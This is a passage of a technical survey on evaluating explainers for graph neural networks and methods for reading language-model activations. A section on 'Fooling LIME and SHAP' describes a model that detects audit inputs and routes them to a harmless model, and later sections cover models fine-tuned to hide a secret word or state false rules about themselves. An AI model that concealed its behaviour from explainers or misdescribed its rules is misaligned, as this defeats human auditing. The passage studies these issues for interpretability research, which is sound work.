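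No method had the highest sufficiency on all nine datasets. RCExplainer did very well on MUTAG but poorly on IMDB-B, whose graphs show which actors have worked together, and on graphs made from film reviews. GNNExplainer's rank also varied between datasets. Kosan and colleagues recommend both methods for sufficiency, although only RCExplainer is trained.

They attribute GNNExplainer's success to its loss, which directly rewards preserving the model's prediction on the graph being explained, whereas a trained selector has to apply what worked on other graphs. They also found that adding edges sometimes lowered sufficiency, for example with PGExplainer on MUTAG. An edge can help or harm an explanation depending on which other edges are already in it, and a ranking that scores each edge separately cannot represent this.

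The benchmark gives little evidence about search-based explainers, because SubgraphX is the only one it includes and was not run on the same set of graphs as the other methods. SubgraphX took about 26.5 hours to explain 435 molecules, or 219 seconds each, so Kosan and colleagues ran it only on the test graphs. They ran the other methods on the full datasets, including the graphs used to train the trained explainers, though three trained explainers gave similar results when run separately on test graphs.

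The benchmark also had to convert SubgraphX's output into a ranking of edges, which it did by counting how many of SubgraphX's 20 best subgraphs contained each edge. The ten edges with the highest counts may never have appeared together in any subgraph that SubgraphX scored, so the benchmark can penalise SubgraphX for an explanation it would not have returned. The benchmark does not include MatchExplainer or EiG-Search.

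High sufficiency didn't guarantee a sensible explanation either. For one mutagenic molecule, RCExplainer's explanation was small and scored well, but Kosan and colleagues write that it would mean nothing to a domain expert. CF²'s explanation overlapped most with the nitro group and ring that chemists hold responsible. This comparison judges plausibility on one molecule, and the GNN may have relied on the bonds RCExplainer chose.

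### How far two explanations of the same graph agree

GNNX-BENCH also measures *stability*, by comparing two explanations of the same graph. The measure is the Jaccard similarity, the number of edges in both explanations divided by the number in at least one:

$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}.$$

Kosan and colleagues set the explanation size to ten edges. If two explanations share eight of them, $J$ is 8/12, or 0.67.

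They ran each explainer with three random seeds on the same GNN. The table gives the average of the three comparisons for each dataset. The last column gives the overlap between explanations of the original GNN and explanations of three GNNs with other architectures, averaged over all six datasets. The bottom row is a rough estimate of the overlap between two random sets of ten edges, based on each dataset's average graph size.

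| Explainer | Kind | Mutagenicity | Proteins | MUTAG | IMDB-B | AIDS | NCI1 | Mean, seeds | Mean, architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCExplainer | trained | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| TAGExplainer | trained | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| PGExplainer | trained | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
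| CF² | fitted to one input | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GNNExplainer | fitted to one input | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Random choice | — | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Lu and colleagues complain that trained explainers vary between runs, and PGExplainer does. Its mean of 0.63 corresponds to almost eight shared edges out of ten, but on Proteins two selectors with different seeds share only about six. RCExplainer varies much less. GNNExplainer varies the most, although it has no trained network. On IMDB-B, two of its explanations share only three edges.

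All the explainers score well on AIDS partly because its molecules are small. They have 16 bonds on average, so any two selections of ten bonds must overlap a lot. On Proteins, where graphs have about 73 edges, GNNExplainer's score of 0.28 is low but still about four times what random selection would give.

An explainer can easily be stable without being faithful. One that always returned the first ten edges in the data file would get a perfect stability score of 1. Unstable explanations are not necessarily wrong, either. Kosan and colleagues found that GNNExplainer's edges changed between seeds but their sufficiency hardly did, and concluded that many graphs have several explanations of similar quality. PGExplainer is more stable than GNNExplainer but often worse at preserving the model's prediction.

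If two GNNs rely on different parts of a graph, a faithful explainer should return different edges for them, so low overlap between architectures may be correct, but it can also come from the random seed. RCExplainer's overlap falls from 0.83 across seeds to 0.52 across architectures. Changing the seed alone has a much smaller effect, so most of the disagreement between architectures must be a response to the GNN. GNNExplainer's overlap barely changes, from 0.46 to 0.44, so a user who saw it give different explanations for two GNNs couldn't tell whether the GNNs or the seeds caused the difference.

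Kosan and colleagues also added random edges to the graphs. The trained explainers' explanations changed less than those of GNNExplainer and CF², and RCExplainer and PGExplainer were the most stable. GNNExplainer was also the least stable under changes to the features of 10% to 50% of the nodes, and an adversarial attack that flipped edges harmed it more than it harmed the trained explainers.

These results favour trained explainers, with two reservations. First, GNNExplainer's explanations can vary between runs on the same graph, so some of its apparent sensitivity to noise may be this ordinary variation. Second, Kosan and colleagues count every change in an explanation as a fault, but extra edges can change what the GNN relies on, and an explanation that stayed the same would then be unfaithful.

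### Random seeds in training and random draws in search

The comparisons across seeds and architectures leave out SubgraphX, so they don't show whether sampled search varies more or less than a trained selector. EiG-Search and MatchExplainer would score 1 across seeds, apart from ties and rounding errors, because neither makes random choices once the GNN and the reference graphs are fixed. That score wouldn't show that they are faithful, since the explainer that returns the first ten edges would also score 1.

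SubgraphX's results vary less between runs when the user allows more computation. In the earlier example, a leaf's average score after 100 draws had a standard error of 0.02. If the true scores of two leaves differ by 0.03, the worse leaf will come out ahead in about one run in seven. With 1,000 draws per leaf, this happens in about one run in 2,500. The search may still miss a better leaf that none of its walks reaches.

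More computation per explanation doesn't reduce the variation of a trained selector. Its developers could train several with different seeds and average their edge scores, but training time would grow with the number of selectors. Training five PGExplainer selectors for Mutagenicity would take about 81 minutes at the speed Lu and colleagues measured.

Users are also less likely to notice the variation with a trained explainer. A downloaded PGExplainer selector returns the same answer every time, so its user has no way to know that a selector trained with another seed would have chosen four different edges out of ten. With SubgraphX, a user can see whether the answers differ by running it twice with different seeds.

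### How masked inputs distort the scores

ACC-AUC, fidelity and sufficiency all depend on the GNN's output for graphs with parts missing, which are out-of-distribution inputs. GNNX-BENCH shows how unusual such graphs can be. Kosan and colleagues tested explainers that look for the smallest change to a graph that makes the GNN change its label. On Mutagenicity, RCExplainer succeeded for about 60% of the molecules, usually by removing one edge. Because molecules seldom consist of separate pieces, Kosan and colleagues expected about 233 of the altered graphs to be connected, but only 70 were. For CF² they expected 207 and found none. In many of these cases the GNN may have changed its label because the molecule was in pieces, not because the removed bond was important.

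Unusual inputs also affect the comparison between the two kinds of explainer. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that a procedure can optimize the evaluation score directly, finding removals that change the prediction as much as possible, whether or not they reflect what the model normally uses. A trained selector can learn to exploit the GNN's errors only if they recur across many graphs, while a search can also exploit an error that affects a single graph.

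One remedy for graphs is to keep the test inputs closer to real ones. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, remove only a random part of the explanation when they compute Fidelity+. For Fidelity−, they keep the explanation together with a random part of the rest of the graph. They average both scores over many draws:

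$$\text{Fidelity+}_{\alpha_1} = f_y(G) - \mathbb{E}\big[f_y(G \setminus R_1)\big], \qquad \text{Fidelity−}_{\alpha_2} = f_y(G) - \mathbb{E}\big[f_y(G_S \cup R_2)\big].$$

Here $R_1$ contains each edge of the explanation with probability $\alpha_1$, and $R_2$ contains each of the other edges with probability $\alpha_2$. Setting $\alpha_1$ to 1 and $\alpha_2$ to 0 gives the ordinary scores.

Each draw gives less information when the inputs are more natural. For an explanation of six edges in a molecule of 20, with $\alpha_1$ at 0.1 and $\alpha_2$ at 0.9, 53% of the draws for Fidelity+ remove no edges, so the GNN's output cannot change. The draws for Fidelity− usually keep about 13 of the other 14 edges. If the explanation is an irrelevant ring, most draws will still include the nitro group that produced the prediction, and the ring will score nearly as well as the nitro group would. Distinguishing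 the two takes many draws, and a comparison of explainers has to use the same values of $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ throughout.

### Retraining the model before scoring

ROAR, the older evaluation method mentioned earlier, handles unusual inputs by training the model on them. It removes the features that an explainer scored highest from every input in the dataset, then retrains the model on the result. If accuracy falls a lot, the explainer must have found important features. In ROAR's first tests, many popular explainers did no better than choosing features at random.

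Cai and colleagues argue that this result is partly an artifact of ROAR, which assumes that removing an explanation removes everything useful for the task. But a model doesn't have to use every useful feature. A GNN might recognise mutagenic molecules by their nitro groups even if another part of the molecule also predicts mutagenicity. An explainer that returns the nitro groups is right about that GNN. But a new GNN trained without the nitro groups can learn to use the other part, so its accuracy stays high and the explainer gets a lower ROAR score.

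Kosan and colleagues retrained GNNs on graphs with the explanations removed, and concluded that explainers hardly capture the real cause of the predictions. The same argument weakens this conclusion. Their result shows that the graphs contain other useful information, but not that the original GNN used it.

Cai and colleagues also describe a problem with negative scores, which they call the *Sign issue*. Suppose an image classifier gives "dog" a raw score of 2 and "wolf" a raw score of 1, which correspond to probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Pointed ears add 0.5 to the dog's raw score and 1.5 to the wolf's. Both are now 2.5, so the probability of "dog" falls to 0.50. An accurate explainer therefore gives the ears a negative score for "dog", even though they are evidence for a dog, because they are stronger evidence for a wolf. ROAR removes the highest-scoring parts of the image first, so the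 ears stay in the picture and the retrained model can use them to recognise dogs.

Ranking features by the absolute value of their scores solves this problem but not the one with unused features. Cai and colleagues therefore prefer to reverse the test and retrain the model on only the highest-scoring features. In one illustration, they removed 90% of each image. Keeping the highest-scoring features gave over 20% higher accuracy than removing them, as ROAR does. Removing the features with the largest absolute scores gave the lowest accuracy, 6% below random removal, as expected if the explainer had found the features that mattered.

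Retraining takes a lot of computation, so they also propose fine-tuning the existing model, or only its last layer. Fine-tuning the last layer with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes is about 100 times faster than full retraining. It also keeps the test closer to the model being explained, because the hidden layers don't change.

Keeping the best features has its own weakness, though, because the retrained model can learn to treat the explainer's choice of features as a code for the answer, as L2X's predictor did. Fine-tuning only the last layer limits this problem, but that layer could still learn the code if the hidden layers pass on the positions of the visible features.

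Search-based explainers can also produce odd results in retraining tests. Kosan and colleagues retrained a GNN on SubgraphX's explanations of Mutagenicity molecules, with one edge per molecule, and got 1.11 times the original accuracy. If the original GNN had its usual accuracy of 87%, the retrained one would have reached about 97% from a single bond per molecule, which no chemist could do. They warn that they had too few graphs for reliable results with SubgraphX, and this result more likely reflects a problem with the test than good explanations.

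### Models built to fool an explainer

A model's developer can also exploit masked inputs. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that discriminate while appearing not to. LIME and Kernel SHAP don't train a network in advance, but both run the model on altered inputs. These inputs often combine values that don't occur together in real data, and a classifier can learn to recognise them.

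Slack and colleagues' system combines a biased model, a harmless-looking model and a detector that sends inputs it judges to be real to the biased model and the rest to the other. In one of their tests, the biased model predicted reoffending from race alone. LIME and SHAP mostly received responses from the harmless-looking model, which depended on features unrelated to race, and their explanations often pointed to those features instead of race.

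The same trick should work on explainers for graphs. The owner of a GNN could train a detector to recognise broken molecules and send them to a second GNN. EiG-Search would then rank edges by the second GNN's outputs, and PGExplainer would train on those outputs. Fidelity scores wouldn't reveal the fraud, because they are also computed on broken molecules. To catch it, an auditor would need to alter molecules in ways that keep them realistic, such as the earlier swap of chlorine for hydrogen, so that the detector sends them to the biased GNN.

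## Trained and training-free ways to read a language model's activations

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. Every layer updates these lists, and the output layer turns the last token's list into probabilities for the next token. Researchers call the list for one token after one layer an *activation*. In Llama 3.1 8B, which appears in several experiments below, an activation has 4,096 numbers.

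Masking parts of a prompt can show which words affected the answer. An activation may also contain information that isn't in the prompt, such as a rhyme the model will use in the next line. To read this information, developers can train a second model to translate activations or reuse the target model's own layers without further training. The risk of training is that the second model may learn to give the right answers without relying on what the target model computed.

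### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The *logit lens*, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist described in 2020, sends an activation from a middle layer straight to the output layer:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, $\mathrm{norm}$ is the model's final rescaling step, and $W_U$ is its output matrix. The result is a probability for every token, as if the model had stopped at layer $\ell$. The method has no weights of its own, but it assumes that middle layers store information in the same format as the final layer.

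Suppose the vocabulary has two words, and the output layer takes the logit for "Paris" from the first number of an activation and the logit for "Rome" from the second. If a middle layer stores its evidence for "Paris" in the second number, its activation might be (0.2, 1.8). If we ignore the rescaling, the logit lens gives "Rome" a probability of 0.83, even though the model will eventually predict "Paris".

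The *tuned lens* of Belrose and colleagues (2023) trains a correction for each layer. It replaces $h_\ell$ with $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ and adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until the probabilities match the model's final output as closely as possible. In the example, the correction could learn to swap the two numbers, giving "Paris" 0.83.

But the correction could also learn too much. Suppose the middle layer encodes only that the country is France, and later layers retrieve the capital. The final output for such prompts is usually "Paris", so training may teach the correction to turn "France" into "Paris". The tuned lens would then show the answer several layers before the model computes it. A linear correction can learn only simple associations like this one, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

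### Probes and control tasks

A *probe* is a classifier trained on activations to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. High accuracy may mean that the activations encode the property, or it may mean that the probe identified each word and memorised which words are nouns.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell these apart. In a *control task*, every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always belong to category 7. The target model cannot have computed these labels, and a probe can predict them only by memorising them word by word. The measure is

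$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Suppose a linear probe scores 0.95 on nouns and verbs and 0.70 on the random labels, while a probe with a hidden layer scores 0.96 and 0.92. Their selectivities are 0.25 and 0.04. The second probe is slightly more accurate on nouns and verbs, but it does almost as well on the random labels, so its accuracy is poor evidence about the target model.

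Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, were not selective. Probes on its first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective. Comparing accuracy alone could therefore be misleading about where the model represents grammar. Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the property it detects, because that property may have no effect on later layers.

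### Explainers that answer in prose

Lenses and probes return tokens or labels. An explainer that returns sentences needs a language model to interpret the activations, and *Patchscopes* and *SelfIE* use one without training it further. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The user runs the target model on a text, such as one about the Eiffel Tower, and saves the activation of the last token. The user then runs a copy of the model on another prompt, such as "The name of the city is", and replaces one of that prompt's activations with the saved one. The text that the copy generates next is the explanation.

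*LatentQA*, by Pan and colleagues (2024), trains the reader model to answer questions about activations. The activations come from conversations in which the assistant was told how to behave, for example to act like a pirate, and the questions are about that behaviour. *Activation Oracles*, by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), extends this training to a wider range of tasks.

| | Patchscopes | Activation Oracles |
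|---|---|---|
| What goes in | one activation and a prompt to complete | one or more activations, their layer number and a question |
| What developers train | nothing, if the reader is a copy of the target model | small weight matrices added to a copy of the target model |
| What comes out | a continuation of the prompt | an answer to the question |

An activation oracle receives its activations through placeholder tokens in the question. After the reader's second layer, the procedure changes the placeholder's activation $h_i$ to

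$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert},$$

where $v_i$ is the activation to explain. If $h_i$ has length 10 and $v_i$ has length 50, the procedure shrinks $v_i$ to length 10 before adding it, so that activations from different layers arrive at a similar scale.

The training set has about a million examples. Some are LatentQA questions, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive, and the rest ask for the tokens just before or after the activations. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training took 10 hours on an H100 graphics processor. The oracle can then answer any number of questions about that model.

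Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the result is "black-box interpretability", because an oracle gives answers without showing how it reached them. Patchscopes needs no training but has the same problem, since nobody can retrace how a copy of Llama turns 4,096 numbers into a sentence. An explainer that answers in prose is therefore opaque even without training, unlike EiG-Search, which a user can replay edge by edge.

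Another approach trains models to describe themselves. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses questions whose answers researchers can measure, such as how replacing an activation changes the output. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the paper found that models explain their own computations better than a different model can.

### Whether the answer comes from the activation

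A prose answer can draw on the target model's computation, on the prompt (much of which survives in the activations), or on facts stored in the reader's own weights. Li and colleagues designed several tests to separate these sources. They began with an existing benchmark that asks for facts such as the currency of a country named in the prompt. For comparison, they gave the same model the prompt and the question as text, without activations.

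| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reader trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Plain text, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

These are average accuracies over six kinds of fact. A reader must at least use the activations to identify the country named in the prompt. But a reader that can already match countries to currencies needs nothing else from them, so the benchmark can't show whether it got any information about the target model's knowledge.

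Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations and passed the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. This method also averaged 0.64. They write that it always beats reading the activations directly when both use a single layer, but their results include exceptions. For example, on identifying the sport an athlete plays, the LatentQA reader scored 0.83 and the reconstruction method scored 0.76.

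A stricter test requires facts that the target model has learned and the reader hasn't. Li and colleagues built *PersonaQA*, a set of biographies of invented people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes. They fine-tuned the target model on the biographies, gave it a person's name and asked the reader about the attributes. When the attributes matched what the name suggested, the LatentQA reader named the right country for 72% of people. After the researchers shuffled the attributes, the figure fell to 3%, and the readers' answers fitted the original attributes better than the shuffled ones. With invented names and attributes, both readers scored zero.

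Patchscopes still named 27% of the favourite board games correctly in the shuffled version, but this may be luck. It produces one output for each of the reader's 32 layers and counts as correct if any output contains the answer. If each output had an independent 1% chance of being right, at least one of the 32 would be right in more than a quarter of cases.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained the reader on facts about the invented people. The LatentQA reader's accuracy, averaged over the six attributes, was 0.24 when the target model had also learned these facts and 0.27 when it had not. So the reader's accuracy did not depend on whether the target model had the facts. Each attribute had at most ten possible values in this experiment, and the reader may have learned only which values were common.

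The zeros are harder to interpret because a model that can name someone's favourite food when asked may not retrieve it while processing only the name, in which case no method could read it from the activations. Karvonen and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their own version of PersonaQA. Their models correctly answered over 80% of open questions about the people, but did little better than chance when the same facts appeared as yes-or-no questions.

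On that version, activation oracles for three open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for the same readers without training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles had trained only on activations from the original models, so they had never seen the biographies. Some of the 14% must be lucky guesses, and running the oracles on the original models, which hadn't seen the biographies either, would show how many.

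Karvonen and colleagues provide better evidence from 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word was in neither the prompt nor the oracle's training data about that model, yet the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. Activation oracles therefore convey some information from the target model, though most of their answers in this test were wrong.

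A user can judge which answers to trust by asking an activation oracle the same question repeatedly. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each question in a secret-word test and kept an answer only if at least eight samples agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the questions still had an answer. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) found that agreement between samples was the best guide to whether a free-text answer was correct, while the oracle's stated numerical confidence was useless. Agreement can't reveal an error that the oracle makes every time, such as a false fact it learned in training.

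The question can also bias the answer by suggesting one. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), one model turns the activation into text without access to the question, and another answers from that text alone, so the user can read everything the answer relied on. But the first model learns to reconstruct the prompt, so this design is better suited to preventing invented answers than to finding secrets.

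### Who checks a sentence

If an explainer highlights a nitro group, a user can check the explanation by deleting the group and running the GNN again. A sentence such as "the model expects the user to speak Russian" doesn't specify anything to delete, so checking it requires deciding what it claims and what would count as evidence. Researchers usually use another language model to make these decisions.

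*Natural language autoencoders* (NLAs) avoid part of this difficulty by scoring a description automatically. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. A verbaliser describes an activation $h$ in words $z$, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the words. Both learn to reduce

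$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstruction. The finished NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

A description can pass this test without being true. The label "text 417" would be enough for a reconstructor with a memorised, numbered list of activations. Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the score rewards text that identifies the activation, whatever the text says about it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related system by Chalnev whose descriptions were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but linear probes classified the same activations better than the system's verbaliser did.

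A true statement can also leave the score unchanged. Suppose an activation of length 1 is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The word "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but left and right cancel out, so the reconstructor's lowest expected error is 2 with or without the word. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* to argue for a different training objective, in which the reconstructor removes noise from a copy of the activation.

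They also had a language model judge descriptions from four published NLAs. When the judge saw only a description, it answered 79% to 86% of questions about the original text correctly and picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. When it also saw the text, it judged 76% to 93% of the claims in the descriptions to be unsupported or false. For example, one text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was right that the passage was about a real name, but it included "Kristopher Ellis" and two other inventions.

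The second figure probably overstates the problem for the claims that matter most, because a statement about what the model plans to write next has no support in the text so far, even if it is correct. Lek and colleagues note that they measure whether the text supports a description, not how well the description matches the model's computation.

Training the verbaliser and the reconstructor together also allows encoding, as it did with L2X. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the wording contained little hidden information.

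Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, did find codes in small models trained on artificial stories whose facts he knew exactly. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false statements, which he measured by changing one claim at a time and checking how much worse the reconstruction became. Jointly trained explainers need an independent check, and he ran one using a reconstructor that had not trained alongside the verbaliser. The share of coded claims that mattered fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

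Dingeto found a different weakness in a published NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B, whose reconstruction depended on only about 2% of the verbaliser's specific claims. Reconstruction held up when he paraphrased the text but collapsed when he masked the content words. The score therefore came mostly from the text's general subject, and false details barely lowered it. The 2% is a lower bound, because the same kind of test recovered a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time.

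An NLA permits a test that resembles deletion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote the description to mention a mouse, used the NLA's trained reconstructor to convert both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model no longer ended the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The test works without a judge to interpret the description, but it depends on the reconstructor.

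### Predicting what the model will do

Researchers can also test an explanation by checking whether it helps someone predict the target model's behaviour. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to follow known rules. Each copy answers yes or no to cases with ten fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, using a decision tree that depends on one to four of those fields. Some copies also learned to state their true rule, some learned to state a false one, and the rest learned only the answers.

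A language model then received ten cases with the copy's answers, plus the output of one interpretability method, and predicted the copy's answers to new cases. In the table, "plain questioning" means prompting the copy to complete "yes, because" or "no, because".

| Extra information | No explanation taught | True explanation taught | False explanation taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the ten cases | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
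| Plain questioning | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Questioning the copies directly worked best when they had learned to state their true rule, but was worse than no extra information when they had learned to state a false one. Relevance patching, a refined gradient method, helped in all three settings. The *sparse autoencoder*, a network trained to split activations into many separate features, did not help, and neither did the logit lens, which requires no training. Whether a method required training was therefore a poor predictor of whether it helped.

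Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method's scores depend on. In the car-buying models, the field being scored explained 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores, and whether the rule used that field explained only another 2%. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. The logit lens mostly showed that the model had read the word "colour", which was already clear from the prompt.

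The gains from gradients are modest. A simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten cases scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% without access to the model's internals. These scores are about as good as the plain gradient's, although the program had the advantage of being designed for rules that were trees. The main comparison also includes no prose explainers.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), a team that included developers of both activation oracles and NLAs, tested the two methods on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function in the same way in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". They collected many such experiments and asked a language model to predict from the original conversation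 whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders all failed to improve its predictions.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the NLA described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. This may be why these tools can find a secret word, which only requires naming the concept, but fail to predict the effect of an edit.

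The same experiments were more useful as training data. Models that learned to predict how edits would change their own answers also improved on prompts from a new source. Training them to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour gave mixed results.
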